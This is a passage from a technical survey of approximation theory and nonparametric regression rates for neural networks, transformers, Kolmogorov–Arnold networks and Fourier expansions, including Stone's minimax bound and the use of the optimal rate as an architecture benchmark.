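Schmidt-Hieber (2020), in *Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function*, remarks that even the huge datasets used in deep learning are far too small to make up for such slow rates, and therefore studies target functions composed of functions of a few variables.

### What Stone's lower bound adds

The calculation so far covers only one kind of estimator, but Stone (1982) proved in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* that no estimator has a better rate. Unlike the earlier lower bounds, which depend on the number of parameters or bits, Stone's bound applies even to methods with unlimited parameters of unlimited precision, because it comes from the limited information in the data.

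The bump functions show where the limit comes from. In the example with 60,000 samples, suppose there are 100 cells and the target has a bump of height 0.005 in each cell, pointing either up or down. An estimator has 600 samples to find the direction in one cell, and the noise is 20 times as large as the bump's height. If the noise is Gaussian, even the best test picks the wrong direction with probability about 0.24. An estimate that lies closer to the wrong bump has a mean squared error of at least 8.3 × 10^(-6) in that cell, which is the mean square of the bump. Every estimator therefore has a worst-case squared error of at least 2 × 10^(-6), compared with 2.5 × 10^(-5) for the cell averages.

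For general s and d, there are K^d = n^(d/(2s+d)) cells with n^(2s/(2s+d)) samples in each. The squared bump height is of order n^(-2s/(2s+d)), so the chance of getting a bump's direction wrong stays about the same as n grows. The lower bound therefore falls at the same rate as the error of the grid estimator.

Stone's theorem also covers the uniform error. Its optimal rate is (log n / n)^(s/(2s+d)), while the square root of the mean squared error falls like n^(-s/(2s+d)). The logarithm arises because the uniform error depends on the largest noise in any cell, which grows with the number of cells. When estimating a derivative of order m, the exponent falls from s/(2s+d) to (s − m)/(2s+d). With s = 2 and d = 20, halving the squared error of a first derivative takes 4,096 times as much data.

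A smaller class of targets can have a faster rate. For analytic functions, *Approximation of Analytic Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) gives the minimax squared error as (log n)^d / n. In one dimension this is close to 1/n, the rate for a model with a fixed number of parameters. But in 20 dimensions, ignoring constants, the expression stays above 1 until n reaches about 10^39, so it provides no useful guarantee for any realistic dataset.

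### Why the doubled rate does not speed up learning

Very deep ReLU networks have a squared approximation error of order W^(-4s/d), but their estimation error is larger than W/n, because each weight can hold about W digits and the data has to determine all of them. If the estimation error were W/n, balancing the two errors would give a rate of n^(-4s/(4s+d)). For s = 2 and d = 20 that is n^(-2/7), which is faster than the n^(-1/6) that Stone proved to be optimal.

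The correct estimation error depends on how many different functions the network can represent. Suppose the target is one of M candidate functions and we pick the candidate with the smallest training error. With Gaussian noise, a wrong candidate at a mean squared distance δ² from the target beats it with a probability of at most

exp(−nδ² / (8σ²)).

There are M − 1 wrong candidates, so the chance of picking a distant one is small once δ² is somewhat larger than 8σ² ln M / n. The squared error is therefore of order (log M)/n, where log M is the number of bits needed to name a candidate. For a network class, the metric entropy replaces log M.

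Ou and Bölcskei prove a general bound of this kind. If a class of functions approximates the target with an error of ε, then the function in the class with the smallest training error has a squared error of at most a constant times

ε² + (H + 1)/n,

where H is the metric entropy of the class at accuracy ε². The constant depends on the noise level and on the largest values that the functions can take.

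For ReLU networks with weights of at most 1, H is of order N²L² log N at the accuracies that matter here. If the width is fixed, this is of order W², and the bound becomes

W^(-4s/d) + W²/n.

This is the expression for the grid with W² in place of W. The two terms are equal when W² = n^(d/(2s+d)), and the squared error is again n^(-2s/(2s+d)). For example, ignoring constants, if s = 2, d = 20 and n = 10^12, the grid needs 10^10 coefficients. The deep network needs 10^5 weights, but each has about 10^5 digits, so the class has entropy of about 10^10 bits. Both methods have a squared error of about 0.01. The doubled rate reduces the number of weights but not the amount of data needed to reach a given error.

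The metric entropy of the target class also gives the optimal rate directly. Under mild conditions, the smallest possible root-mean-square error κ solves

κ² = (metric entropy of the target class at accuracy κ) / n.

For the Hölder ball, the entropy is of order κ^(-d/s), which gives κ² = n^(-2s/(2s+d)) without reference to any particular method. Ou and Bölcskei derive from this that minimizing the training error over a class is optimal if the class approximates every target with an error of order κ and its entropy is at most a constant times that of the target class. This condition applies to networks and other methods alike.

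### A network with too many connections

A network that approximates well can still learn slowly if the class of networks it is chosen from is too large. Tang (2025), in *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks*, analyses an example from Farrell and colleagues (2021). They started from Yarotsky's ReLU network, which has roughly ε^(-d/s) parallel subnetworks, and made it fully connected by adding connections between all units of neighbouring layers. The approximation does not need these connections, but training can use them to fit noise.

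Up to logarithmic factors, the number of weights rises from ε^(-d/s) to ε^(-2d/s), and the guaranteed squared error then falls only like n^(-s/(s+d)). For s = 2 and d = 20, this rate is n^(-1/11), so halving the guaranteed error takes 2,048 times as much data instead of 64 times as much.

Tang rearranges the computation so that the width is only about ε^(-d/(2s)). A fully connected network of this width has about ε^(-d/s) weights, up to a logarithmic factor, and the bound improves to n^(-2s/(2s+d)) · (log n)^4. The result covers whole-number smoothness and bounded outputs Y, and it allows weights of any size and loss functions other than the squared error.

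### Regression without logarithmic factors

Logarithmic factors like Tang's can be large. Ou and Bölcskei report that the best earlier bound for fully connected ReLU networks, for Lipschitz functions of one variable, was of order (log n)^6 · n^(-2/3). At n = one million, n^(-2/3) is 10^(-4), but (log n)^6 is about 7 million, so the product is about 700. Unless its constant is tiny, the bound gives no useful guarantee for a function whose values lie between −1 and 1.

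Ou and Bölcskei removed the logarithmic factor for these functions. They used networks of fixed width, with weights of at most 1 and a depth of order n^(1/6), and measured the size of the network class by its metric entropy. The earlier proof allowed arbitrarily large weights and used the VC dimension instead. Li and colleagues also reached the rate without logarithms for s up to 1, but they used a specially designed activation function.

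In October 2026, Nagler proved the result for ReLU networks with every smoothness and dimension. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise and independent random inputs from any distribution on the cube. The width and depth must satisfy

N² L² log N ≈ n^(d/(2s+d)),

all weights lie between −1 and 1, and a final step clips the output to the same range. The training error must be within n^(-2s/(2s+d)) of the smallest value that any network in the class can reach. The worst-case squared error on the Hölder ball is then at most a constant times n^(-2s/(2s+d)), where the constant depends only on s, d and the noise level.

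The proof inserts Nagler's approximation theorem into the bound of Ou and Bölcskei. The squared approximation error is of order n^(-2s/(2s+d)). The entropy is of order n^(d/(2s+d)), so the entropy divided by n is also of order n^(-2s/(2s+d)).

Any combination of width and depth that satisfies the condition has the same guarantee. For n = 10^12, s = 2 and d = 20, the product N²L² log N has to be about 10^10. Up to constants, a network of width 1,000 and depth 38 satisfies this, as does one of width 100 and depth 466. The required product depends on s, so the theorem assumes that we know the smoothness of the target.

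The proof needs the limit on the weights. With unlimited weights the entropy is infinite, even if the network clips its output. If the weights grow exponentially with the depth, as in some earlier constructions, the entropy rises to order N²L³ log N. For networks of fixed width, the bound then gives an error rate of only n^(-4s/(4s+3d)). At that rate, halving the error for s = 2 and d = 20 would take about 360 times as much data.

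The condition on the training error is also hard to avoid. Schmidt-Hieber proved that sparse ReLU networks, in which most weights are zero, reach the optimal rate up to logarithmic factors if and only if their training error is nearly minimal. If training stops well above the minimum, the gap also appears in the prediction error. These networks may have more potential weights than there are samples, as long as only about n^(d/(2s+d)) · log n are nonzero. Neither theorem shows that gradient descent gets close enough to the minimum.

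### Transformers on Hölder targets

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, takes a sequence of vectors called tokens. Its feed-forward blocks are small ReLU networks that process each token separately with the same weights. Its attention layers add to each token a weighted sum over all the tokens, which lets information pass between them. A target function of the whole sequence depends on every number in every token, so for ten tokens of two numbers each, the input dimension d is 20.

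*Standard Transformers Achieve the Minimax Rate in Nonparametric Regression with $C^{s,\lambda}$ Targets* (Lai and Sun, 2026) proves that transformers can approximate Hölder functions of any smoothness to error ε with about ε^(-d/s) parameters, the classical rate. Almost all of these parameters are in the feed-forward blocks, and the number in the attention layers does not grow as ε shrinks. The attention layers are necessary because a feed-forward block processes only one token at a time, while the cell that contains the input depends on all the tokens.

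For regression, Lai and Sun assume Gaussian noise and a transformer that minimizes the training error exactly. The transformer has as many attention layers as there are tokens, a feed-forward depth of order log n, and about n^(d/(2s+d)) parameters. It clips its output at a known bound on the target. With a probability close to 1, the squared error is at most of order

n^(-2s/(2s+d)) · (log n)².

Apart from the logarithms, this is the minimax regression rate. By Stone's bound, attention could not have improved the exponent.

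The constants are too large to be practical. The number of attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, does not depend on n, but it includes a factor of 3^d, which is about 3.5 billion for d = 20. The theorem also allows weights to grow as a power of n, about n^5 for d = 20 and s = 2.

### Regression inside a prompt

Language models can also learn from examples in their input without changing their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (Ching, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) studies it as a regression problem. The prompt contains n samples (X_i, Y_i) of an unknown function and one more input, the query. The transformer has to predict the output at the query. The function can differ from prompt to prompt.

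The proof constructs a transformer that imitates a classical method, the local polynomial estimator. For each query, this method fits a polynomial to the samples within a distance of about h = n^(-1/(2s+d)), giving closer samples more weight, and returns the polynomial's value at the query. The number of samples within this distance is of order n · h^d = n^(2s/(2s+d)), so averaging their noise leaves a variance of order n^(-2s/(2s+d)), the minimax regression rate.

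The transformer carries out the method in three stages:

1. Three blocks, each an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, subtract the query from every X_i, divide by h and compute the weight of each sample.
2. About log n blocks multiply the coordinates together to obtain the terms of the polynomial, such as x_1², x_1x_2 and x_2².
3. About log n further blocks find the polynomial's coefficients by gradient descent, starting from an initial guess and repeatedly moving them in the direction that reduces the weighted squared error.

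Attention suits the third stage because the gradient is a sum over all samples, where each sample contributes its remaining error times its polynomial terms. With high probability, the fitting problem is well conditioned, so each step shrinks the distance to the solution by a constant factor. About log n steps are then enough for an error of order 1/n.

The transformer has on the order of log n parameters, whereas earlier in-context constructions needed a power of n. This is consistent with the lower bounds for approximation because the weights store a general fitting method and the prompt contains the information about the target.

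The weights still have to come from training on other prompts. Ching and colleagues assume that each training prompt contains a function drawn at random from some distribution on the Hölder ball, with bounded noise and inputs that cover the whole cube. If the transformer minimizes the training error over at least a constant times

n^(2s/(2s+d)) · (log n)³

such prompts, its squared error on new prompts is of order n^(-2s/(2s+d)), without a logarithm. For s = 2, d = 20 and n = one million, the expression is about 30,000. An earlier construction by Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki needs about 10^12 prompts by the same reckoning, which leaves out constants in both cases.

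The guarantee is an average over functions from the training distribution. That distribution can be any distribution on the Hölder ball, but the guarantee does not cover a prompt whose function comes from a different one. The training error can exceed its minimum by order n^(-2s/(2s+d)) without worsening the error rate. Ching and colleagues note that standard training methods such as Adam are not guaranteed in general to get that close.

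As with Lai and Sun's theorem, the constants are large in high dimensions. For s = 2 and d = 20, the local polynomial has 231 coefficients, and each block of the transformer has about 23 million parameters. In the proof, a sample counts as nearby only if its coordinate differences from the query add up to less than h. If the inputs are spread evenly over the cube, n must be about 10^88 for this region to contain 231 samples on average. A kernel (the rule for weighting nearby samples) with a wider reach would greatly reduce the required n, and Ching and colleagues expect the result to hold for other common kernels.

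Their experiment uses a much easier setting, with three input variables, s = 3, very little noise, and prompts of 15 to 35 samples. They trained a transformer with 12 blocks and about 8.7 million parameters on 32 million random prompts. Its error varied with n similarly to a local cubic estimator's, but was lower. The comparison favours the transformer in one respect, because it had trained on functions from the same distribution as the test functions, while the local estimator had only the samples in each prompt.

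## Why is the optimal rate used to judge architectures, and does it tell them apart?

ReLU networks, networks with smooth activation functions and transformers all reach the optimal rate on the Hölder ball, some up to a logarithmic factor. Researchers often present such a result as evidence that an architecture is well designed.

### The argument for the benchmark

DeVore gave the reasoning for numerical methods in general in 1998. If someone proves that a method reaches the best order of error for a class of functions, they can be sure that "we have done the best possible", apart from the constant. If the proof fails, DeVore advises finding out why.

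Researchers now apply the same reasoning to neural networks. Liu, Chatzi and Lai (2025), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov–Arnold Network Regression Estimators*, call Stone's minimax regression rate "the benchmark against which modern architectures are judged". Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, describe Sobolev balls as "a canonical approximation benchmark". The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

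- Premise: The Hölder ball assumes little about the target, only a limit on how fast it and its derivatives change. It therefore covers targets from many different applications.
- Premise: No weighted sum of fixed functions, no method with continuous weight assignment, and no method with a fixed number of digits per parameter has a worst-case error below order W^(-s/d).
- Conclusion: An architecture that reaches this order needs at most a constant times the minimum number of parameters. An architecture with a slower rate has a defect that no training method can repair.

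A single layer of ReLU units has such a defect. On curved functions of one variable, its error falls no faster than W^(-2), while the classical rate for s = 5 is W^(-5). Ignoring constants, it needs 1,000 parameters instead of 16 to reach an error of 10^(-6), and a million instead of 250 to reach 10^(-12). Better training would not help, because this limit holds for every choice of weights.

### What the Hölder ball leaves out

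The first premise fails for functions with jumps, because no Hölder ball contains them. For example, the brightness of a photograph jumps at the edge of an object, and a yes-or-no decision jumps at its boundary. A Hölder ball also applies the same limit on roughness everywhere, which favours methods that treat all places alike.

Siegel gives the exact condition for piecewise polynomials. Suppose that the class limits the size of the s-th derivatives in the L_q norm, and that the L_p norm measures the error. These norms are averages that give more weight to extreme values as q or p increases, and at infinity they become the maximum. A fixed, equally spaced grid reaches the classical rate if p ≤ q. If p > q, the grid has to adapt to the target. (In both cases s/d must exceed 1/q − 1/p, since otherwise there may be no rate at all.)

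The Hölder ball limits the maximum, so q is infinite and p ≤ q always holds. A fixed grid therefore has the same rate as every adaptive grid, so the benchmark cannot show whether an architecture adapts.

### Fixed and adaptive methods

Adaptive methods do better than fixed grids on classes whose functions can be steep in a few places. DeVore recounts a 1961 theorem of Jean-Pierre Kahane about continuous functions of one variable. If the function's rises and falls add up to M, approximating it by a constant on each of n freely chosen cells gives an error of at most M/(2n), and only these functions have such a bound for every n. With a grid fixed in advance, the error can be ½ however fine the grid, because the function may rise from 0 to 1 inside a single cell.

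An algorithm can find good cells without knowing the target's shape. It starts with the whole interval and keeps halving every cell on which the target changes by more than a set tolerance. For √x and an error of 0.01, it stops with 72 cells, compared with 50 for the best choice of cells and 2,500 for equal cells. DeVore proves that the algorithm uses on the order of 1/ε cells under a condition only slightly stronger than Kahane's.

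The same difference appears in regression if the target in the earlier example, with 60,000 samples and noise of standard deviation 0.1, instead jumps from 0 to 1 at an unknown point. With K equal cells, the cell that contains the jump contributes up to 1/(4K) to the squared error. The total error is smallest at K ≈ 1,225, where it is 4.1 × 10^(-4), about 16 times the error for a Lipschitz target. An estimator that locates the jump and averages the samples on each side has an error below 10^(-5).

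David Donoho and Iain Johnstone turned this observation into theorems in the 1990s by studying wavelet shrinkage, which estimates all wavelet coefficients from the data and removes those too small to stand out from the noise. For functions with a bounded total of rises and falls, its squared error falls like n^(-2/3), up to a logarithm. A linear estimator, which fixes the weight of every sample before seeing the Y values, cannot do better than n^(-1/2). On the Hölder ball, both kinds of estimator have the same rate.

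Deep ReLU networks belong to the adaptive group. In 2018, Taiji Suzuki proved that they reach the minimax regression rate on Besov classes, up to logarithmic factors, including on classes where every linear estimator converges more slowly. Philipp Petersen and Felix Voigtlaender studied targets that are smooth except for jumps along smooth boundaries. In two dimensions, for example, a target can be 1 above a curve x_2 = h(x_1) and 0 below it, where h has smoothness 2. For a root-mean-square error of 0.01, ignoring constants, the requirements are as follows.

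| Method | How it represents the boundary | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Equal squares | 10,000 squares per side, of which about 10,000 meet the curve | 10^8 |
| Adaptive squares | small squares only along the curve | 10^4 |
| ReLU network | computes h(x_1) to within 0.0001, subtracts it from x_2 and applies a steep ramp | 10^2 |

The network needs few parameters because it only has to approximate h, a function of one variable. In d dimensions, Petersen and Voigtlaender obtain an error of ε with about ε^(-2(d−1)/s) nonzero weights, where s is the smoothness of the pieces and their boundaries. They prove that this number of weights is optimal if the number of digits per weight grows only like log(1/ε).

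Liu, Cheng and Liao (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks are Adaptive to Function Regularity and Data Distribution*, drop the assumption that the boundaries are smooth. They prove approximation and regression rates for deep ReLU networks on the class of all functions that a tree of successively halved cubes can approximate efficiently. The network only has to minimize the training error, whereas classical adaptive methods need a separate rule for placing knots or choosing bandwidths. These results show a strength of deep networks that the Hölder benchmark does not.

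### The choice of error measure

The usual uniform error is unsuitable for targets with jumps. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so if the target has a jump of height 1, the network's uniform error is at least ½, however large the network is. Theorems about piecewise smooth targets therefore use an average error.

For differential equations, the approximation's derivatives often have to be accurate too. The bumps used in the lower bounds have height K^(-s) and width 1/K, so their derivatives of order m have size K^(m−s). The best rate for derivatives of order m is therefore (s − m)/d under the same conditions as before. For s = 3 and d = 2, the rate is 3/2 for the function, 1 for its first derivatives and 1/2 for its second derivatives.

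ReLU networks, including the architecture with the doubled rate in the uniform error, do not converge in this measure. Their output is made of linear pieces, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists, while the second derivative of x² is 2. A smooth activation function avoids the problem.

### Constants and finite sizes

A rate ignores constants, although these can depend exponentially on d. Liu, Chatzi and Lai prove a regression bound for targets that contain products of d functions of one variable each. If the factors can be as large as M′, an error of δ in one factor can change the product by δ · (M′)^(d−1). The bound on the squared error therefore includes the factor

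(M′)^(2(d−1)).

For M′ = 2 and d = 20 this is 2^38, or about 2.7 × 10^11. The rate for smoothness 2 is fast, n^(-4/5) up to logarithms, but compensating for the constant takes about 2 × 10^14 times as much data. The theorem gives an upper bound, so the true error may be much smaller. Still, a theorem of this kind can have an exponent that doesn't depend on d and give no useful guarantee in high dimensions.

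Constants also matter in lower bounds. Suppose a theorem proves that an error of ε requires at least c · ε^(-d) parameters. If c = 10^(-d), the bound at ε = 0.1 is one parameter in every dimension. The exponent alone therefore does not prove that the number of parameters needed for a fixed accuracy grows with d.

Finally, differences between rates may appear only in networks larger than anyone uses. For s = 2 and d = 20, the classical rate is 0.1 and the doubled rate is 0.2. At a billion parameters, W^(-0.1) is 0.126 and W^(-0.2) is 0.016, so the two error bounds would be about equal if the constant for the doubled rate were eight times as large.

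### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

A dispute about Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) shows how researchers use the benchmark. An ordinary network, often called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), has a number on each connection and a fixed activation function in each unit. A KAN has a learnable function of one variable on each connection, and its units only add. In the standard version these functions are splines of degree k on G intervals. Each spline has G + k coefficients, so the number of parameters is (G + k) times the number of connections.

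For example, a KAN with two inputs, two hidden units and one output can compute xy using the same difference of squares as a ReLU network. The first four connections compute x/2, y/2, x/2 and −y/2, so the hidden units hold (x + y)/2 and (x − y)/2, and the last two connections compute t² and −t². Cubic splines represent all six functions exactly. With five intervals per spline, the network has 48 parameters.

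The idea comes from a 1957 theorem of Kolmogorov, which his student Vladimir Arnold helped to develop. Every continuous function of d variables is a sum of 2d + 1 terms of the form

g(ψ_1(x_1) + ψ_2(x_2) + … + ψ_d(x_d)),

where g and the ψ_j are continuous functions of one variable. This seems to remove the curse of dimensionality, because approximating functions of one variable is cheap. But the outer functions g can be extremely irregular even when the target is smooth, and a spline approximates such functions poorly.

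When Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and others introduced KANs in 2024, they assumed that the target has a representation with smooth one-variable functions. Under this assumption, the error falls like G^(-(k+1)), or G^(-4) for cubic splines, in every dimension, which they described as beating the curse of dimensionality. They reported that KANs followed the predicted rate on five test functions, while MLPs improved more slowly and then levelled off.

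Later results separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of the assumption. Yixuan Wang and colleagues showed in 2025 that KANs can imitate deep ReLU networks, so they also reach the doubled rate on Sobolev classes. Ni and colleagues proved the corresponding limitation for KANs of any depth. Their class consists of the functions whose derivatives up to order s are continuous and lie between −1 and 1, for whole numbers s, which is close to the Hölder ball. The proof has three steps:

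1. Each spline is a weighted sum of shifted functions max(x − τ, 0)^k. Replacing every connection by such a sum turns the KAN into an MLP with the activation function max(z, 0)^k.
2. The MLP has at most a constant times P² weights, where P is the number of spline coefficients.
3. The bumps and the VC dimension give a lower bound on the number of weights in the MLP, and the square root of this bound applies to P.

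The result is

P ≥ c · (ε_0/ε)^(d/(4s)),

where c depends only on the spline degree and ε_0 only on s. Since neither depends on d, the number of coefficients grows exponentially with the dimension at every fixed accuracy below ε_0. For s = 1, the proof gives an ε_0 just below 1/12. At an error of 0.01, the bound is then about 40,000 for d = 20 and 10^23 for d = 100, times c.

The exponent d/(4s) in the lower bound is half the exponent d/(2s) in Wang's construction. They differ because the second step counts all the weights of the MLP, although most are zero. The sign-counting proof for ReLU networks needs to count only the weights that vary, whose number is proportional to P. Counting only these raises the lower bound's exponent to d/(2s), so the doubled rate is also the limit for KANs.

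The regression results follow the same pattern. Liu, Chatzi and Lai consider targets with a fixed number of terms of Kolmogorov's form, where the one-variable functions have smoothness s. The KAN with the smallest training error has a squared error of order

(log n / n)^(2s/(2s+1)).

In any dimension, this matches the minimax regression rate for functions of one variable up to the logarithm, and no estimator does better on this class. Liu, Chatzi and Lai attribute the faster rate to the assumption about the target, since Stone's lower bound for the full class also applies to KANs.

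MLPs have similar guarantees on structured targets. Hrushikesh Mhaskar, Tomaso Poggio and colleagues had shown by 2017 that if a tree of d − 1 functions of two variables computes the target, a network with the same tree structure needs about (d − 1) · ε^(-2/s) units. For d = 100, s = 2 and ε = 0.01, that is about 10,000 units, compared with the classical count of 10^100 for arbitrary functions of 100 variables.

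Kratsios and Furuya (2025), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, add residual connections to KANs, which pass each layer's input directly to its output. They prove that these KANs reach the optimal rate on Besov classes even when the error includes derivatives. To make the output smooth enough, they leave out the low-degree splines. In their small experiment, KANs with and without residual connections had similar errors on targets of many degrees of smoothness.

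### What the benchmark misses in this comparison

KANs and MLPs both meet the worst-case benchmark, but they perform very differently in experiments. Ni and colleagues built KANs by hand for four of the original five test functions. They converted each KAN into an MLP with the activation function max(z, 0)³ and exactly the same output. These MLPs had more parameters, but they could reach an accuracy that the trained MLPs in the original comparison had not.

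In another experiment, each target was a sum of one-variable functions, such as squares or sine waves, each applied to a weighted sum of some of the inputs. For squares, medium-sized KANs had a large advantage over MLPs when each term used only one input. The advantage shrank sharply when the terms combined several inputs, and the smallest MLPs then usually beat KANs of the same size. The largest KANs had lower error than the largest MLPs on all the square targets with 16 inputs.

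The two architectures differed most clearly on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Ni and colleagues trained both on the correct labels and on random labels, which a network can only memorize. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new images for the correct labels, and on the training images for the random labels.

| Parameters, at most | Correct labels, MLP | Correct labels, KAN | Random labels, MLP | Random labels, KAN |
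|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 87.5 | 54.8 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| 20,000 | 94.9 | 89.6 | 18.2 | 13.4 |
| 100,000 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 47.6 | 16.9 |
| 500,000 | 98.6 | 97.3 | 100.0 | 19.4 |

With half a million parameters, the ReLU network memorized every random label, while the KAN memorized fewer than one in five (guessing would get one in ten). No approximation rate predicts this difference, which may come as much from training as from what the networks can represent.

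### A theorem for almost every architecture

In *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (June 2026), Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues proved that architectures normally achieve the optimal rate. Their theorems cover feedforward architectures, in which information flows from input to output without loops. The operations may take several inputs at once, as attention and layer normalization do, and the architecture must be able to run them in parallel.

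Each operation must also be definable in an o-minimal structure, a condition from mathematical logic that excludes functions that change their behaviour infinitely often. The ReLU, the sigmoid and attention satisfy this condition. A sine wave on the entire real line does not, because it has infinitely many separate zeros. The condition also excludes the activation functions that let networks of fixed size reach any accuracy.

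Within this family, an architecture can approximate every continuous function if and only if at least one of its operations is not affine, meaning not just a weighted sum plus a constant. The classical theorem for a single hidden layer requires an activation function that is not a polynomial. With the activation function z², for example, one layer can produce only polynomials of degree at most 2. A second layer raises the maximum degree to 4 and a third to 8, so deep networks can produce polynomials of every degree, which can approximate every continuous function.

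For the rates, Kratsios and colleagues assume an operation that is not piecewise linear. (Yarotsky's construction already covers the ReLU.) They prove that such an operation f has a point b at which some second derivative c, possibly with respect to two different inputs i and j, is not zero. As with softplus, differences of f then give squares when h is small:

x² ≈ [f(b + hx·e_i + hx·e_j) − f(b + hx·e_i) − f(b + hx·e_j) + f(b)] / (c h²),

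where e_i and e_j are steps of length 1 in the two inputs.

The gate f(u, v) = u · sigmoid(v), which lets one signal control another, has a mixed second derivative of ¼ at b = (0, 0). With h = 0.1 and x = 1, the formula approximates x² = 1 as 0.9992. Products can be built from squares, and further constructions give maxima and absolute values. These are enough to compute splines and wavelets.

The resulting networks approximate functions of Besov smoothness s with an average error of ε, using about

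ε^(-d/s) · log²(1/ε)

nonzero weights and a depth of order log²(1/ε). Up to the logarithms, this is the classical rate. Kratsios and colleagues conclude that "approximation power is a baseline rather than a differentiator". They recommend comparing architectures by their built-in assumptions, symmetries, stability, scalability and behaviour in training.

The theorem covers only the case where the same L_p norm measures both smoothness and error, and there a fixed grid already reaches the classical rate. It therefore does not show that every architecture adapts to jumps and steep places as deep ReLU networks do. It also does not cover the uniform error on Besov classes.

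The result also depends on counting only nonzero weights. The network's width is also of order ε^(-d/s), so fully connecting neighbouring layers would roughly square the number of weights, as in the ReLU construction that Tang redesigned. Kratsios and colleagues also don't count precision or training time, although computing squares accurately again requires large weights.

The theorem does not cover architectures with restricted weights. For example, a convolutional network that applies the same weights at every position of an image and then averages over all positions gives the same output when an object moves, apart from effects at the borders. It therefore cannot approximate a function that depends on where the object is. This restriction is useful for recognizing objects, but it counts as a failure when the network must approximate every function in the Hölder ball.

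### What the benchmark can still decide

Because of the theorem of Kratsios and colleagues, merely showing that an architecture reaches the classical rate is weak evidence in its favour. Approximation theory can still distinguish between designs by when they reach a rate, such as the limit on smoothness for a single ReLU layer, and by what they require to reach it, such as the long weights of very deep networks. An engineer who needs very accurate approximations of smooth functions of a few variables therefore has reason to add layers to a shallow ReLU network or choose a smooth activation function. The rate gives no such reason for rougher targets in many dimensions.

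The rate also helps to choose the size of a model. For KANs, Liu, Chatzi and Lai derive that the number of knots per spline should grow like n^(1/(2s+1)), up to a logarithmic factor. For s = 2, this gives about 9 knots for 60,000 samples and 36 for 60 million, up to constants. When s is unknown, one can fit KANs with 1, 2, 4, 8 and more knots and choose the one with the smallest sum of training error and a penalty proportional to the number of coefficients times (log n)/n. Liu, Chatzi and Lai prove that this choice reaches the same rate for every s no larger than the order of the splines.

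## When does a Fourier expansion do better?

A Fourier expansion represents a function as a sum of waves. For a function f of one variable on the interval from 0 to 1, it is

f(x) = a_0 + a_1 cos(2πx) + b_1 sin(2πx) + a_2 cos(4πx) + b_2 sin(4πx) + …

The waves cos(2πkx) and sin(2πkx) have frequency k, meaning they complete k oscillations on the interval. The coefficient a_0 is the mean of f, a_k is twice the mean of f(x) cos(2πkx), and b_k is twice the mean of f(x) sin(2πkx). An expansion up to frequency n requires storing 2n + 1 coefficients. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk note that this truncated expansion is also a neural network. It has one hidden layer, sine activation, and first-layer weights that do not depend on f.

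Every wave in a Fourier expansion has the same value at 0 and at 1, so the expansion suits periodic functions, which stay smooth when we repeat them end to end. The periodic Hölder ball contains the functions that stay in the Hölder ball when repeated this way.

A Fourier expansion has the same worst-case rate as the grid on the periodic Hölder ball. On a particular function or a different class of functions, it can do better or worse, and the errors sometimes differ by a factor of thousands.

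### A tie on the periodic Hölder ball

Dunham Jackson proved in 1911 that sums of waves reach the classical rate. If the derivative of order r of a periodic function stays between −1 and 1, then some sum of waves with frequencies below n has an error of at most a constant times n^(-r) at every input. The same holds for smoothness s between whole numbers. Naum Akhiezer, Mark Krein and Jean Favard later found the best constants. For Lipschitz functions of period 1, the bound is

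error ≤ 1/(4n).

An error of 0.01 therefore needs frequencies up to 24, or 49 numbers, compared with 50 for a grid of constants. No other 49 basis functions have a smaller worst-case error, because the bumps used to prove the linear lower bound are zero at the ends of the interval and so belong to the periodic ball too.

For s up to 1, the proof takes a weighted average of f around each point:

T(x) = ∫ f(x − t) J(t) dt.

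Jackson's weights J(t) are nonnegative, add up to 1 and are a sum of waves with frequencies up to n, so T is too. Almost all the weight lies within a distance of about 1/n from t = 0. Since f changes by at most |t|^s over a distance t, the average differs from f(x) by at most a constant times n^(-s).

Unlike T, the plain partial sum keeps the coefficients a_k and b_k up to frequency n and drops the rest. It is also a weighted average of f, but some of its weights are negative, and the absolute values of all the weights add up to Λ, which is about 0.41 · ln n + 1.27. If T is the best sum of waves up to frequency n, the partial sum reproduces T exactly, so its error comes only from the remainder f − T and is at most 1 + Λ times the best possible error. This factor is about 3.6 for n = 24 and 8 for n = 1,000,000. The error for the worst functions in the ball does include a logarithmic factor,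 but that factor disappears if we measure the error as an average square, because the partial sum is then the best approximation.

Sergei Bernstein proved a converse in 1912. Suppose that for every n some sum of waves up to frequency n approximates f with an error of at most n^(-s), where s is between 0 and 1. Then f satisfies a Hölder condition with exponent s. To see why, write T_n for these sums and split f into blocks:

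f = T_1 + (T_2 − T_1) + (T_4 − T_2) + (T_8 − T_4) + …

The block T_2m − T_m is at most 2m^(-s) in size. Bernstein also showed that a sum of waves up to frequency n with values between −A and A has slope at most 2πnA, so this block has slope at most 8π · m^(1−s). Between two points at distance h, every block changes little, either because its slope is small (m below 1/h) or because the block itself is small (m above 1/h). The changes in each group add up to at most a constant times h^s.

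The theorem extends to larger s, with a slightly weaker conclusion when s is a whole number. It implies that the expansion can converge faster than n^(-s) only on functions smoother than s. The rate also improves automatically as the target gets smoother. With frequencies below n, the best constant for s = 2 gives an error of at most 1/(32n²), so an error of 10^(-6) takes 353 numbers, compared with 499,999 for s = 1. A grid's rate also improves with smoothness, but only up to a limit set by the degree of its polynomials.

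In d variables, each term is a product of d waves, one per variable, so there are (2n + 1)^d terms with frequencies up to n. The error is still of order n^(-s), which is W^(-s/d) in terms of the number of parameters W. With ten variables and frequencies up to 24, the expansion has 49^10 terms, or about 8 × 10^16.

### Waves, kinks and jumps

The comparison changes when the target is a single known function. The table shows how many terms, pieces or units keep the error to at most 0.01 at every input.

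| Function on [0,1] | Waves, in a plain partial sum | Constant pieces of equal length | ReLU units in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin(2π · 100x) | 1 | 31,416 | about 2,200 |
| sin(2π · 100.5x) | about 6,400 | about 31,600 | about 2,200 |
| distance of x from ½ | 6, plus a constant | 50 | 2 |
| x | impossible | 50 | 1 |

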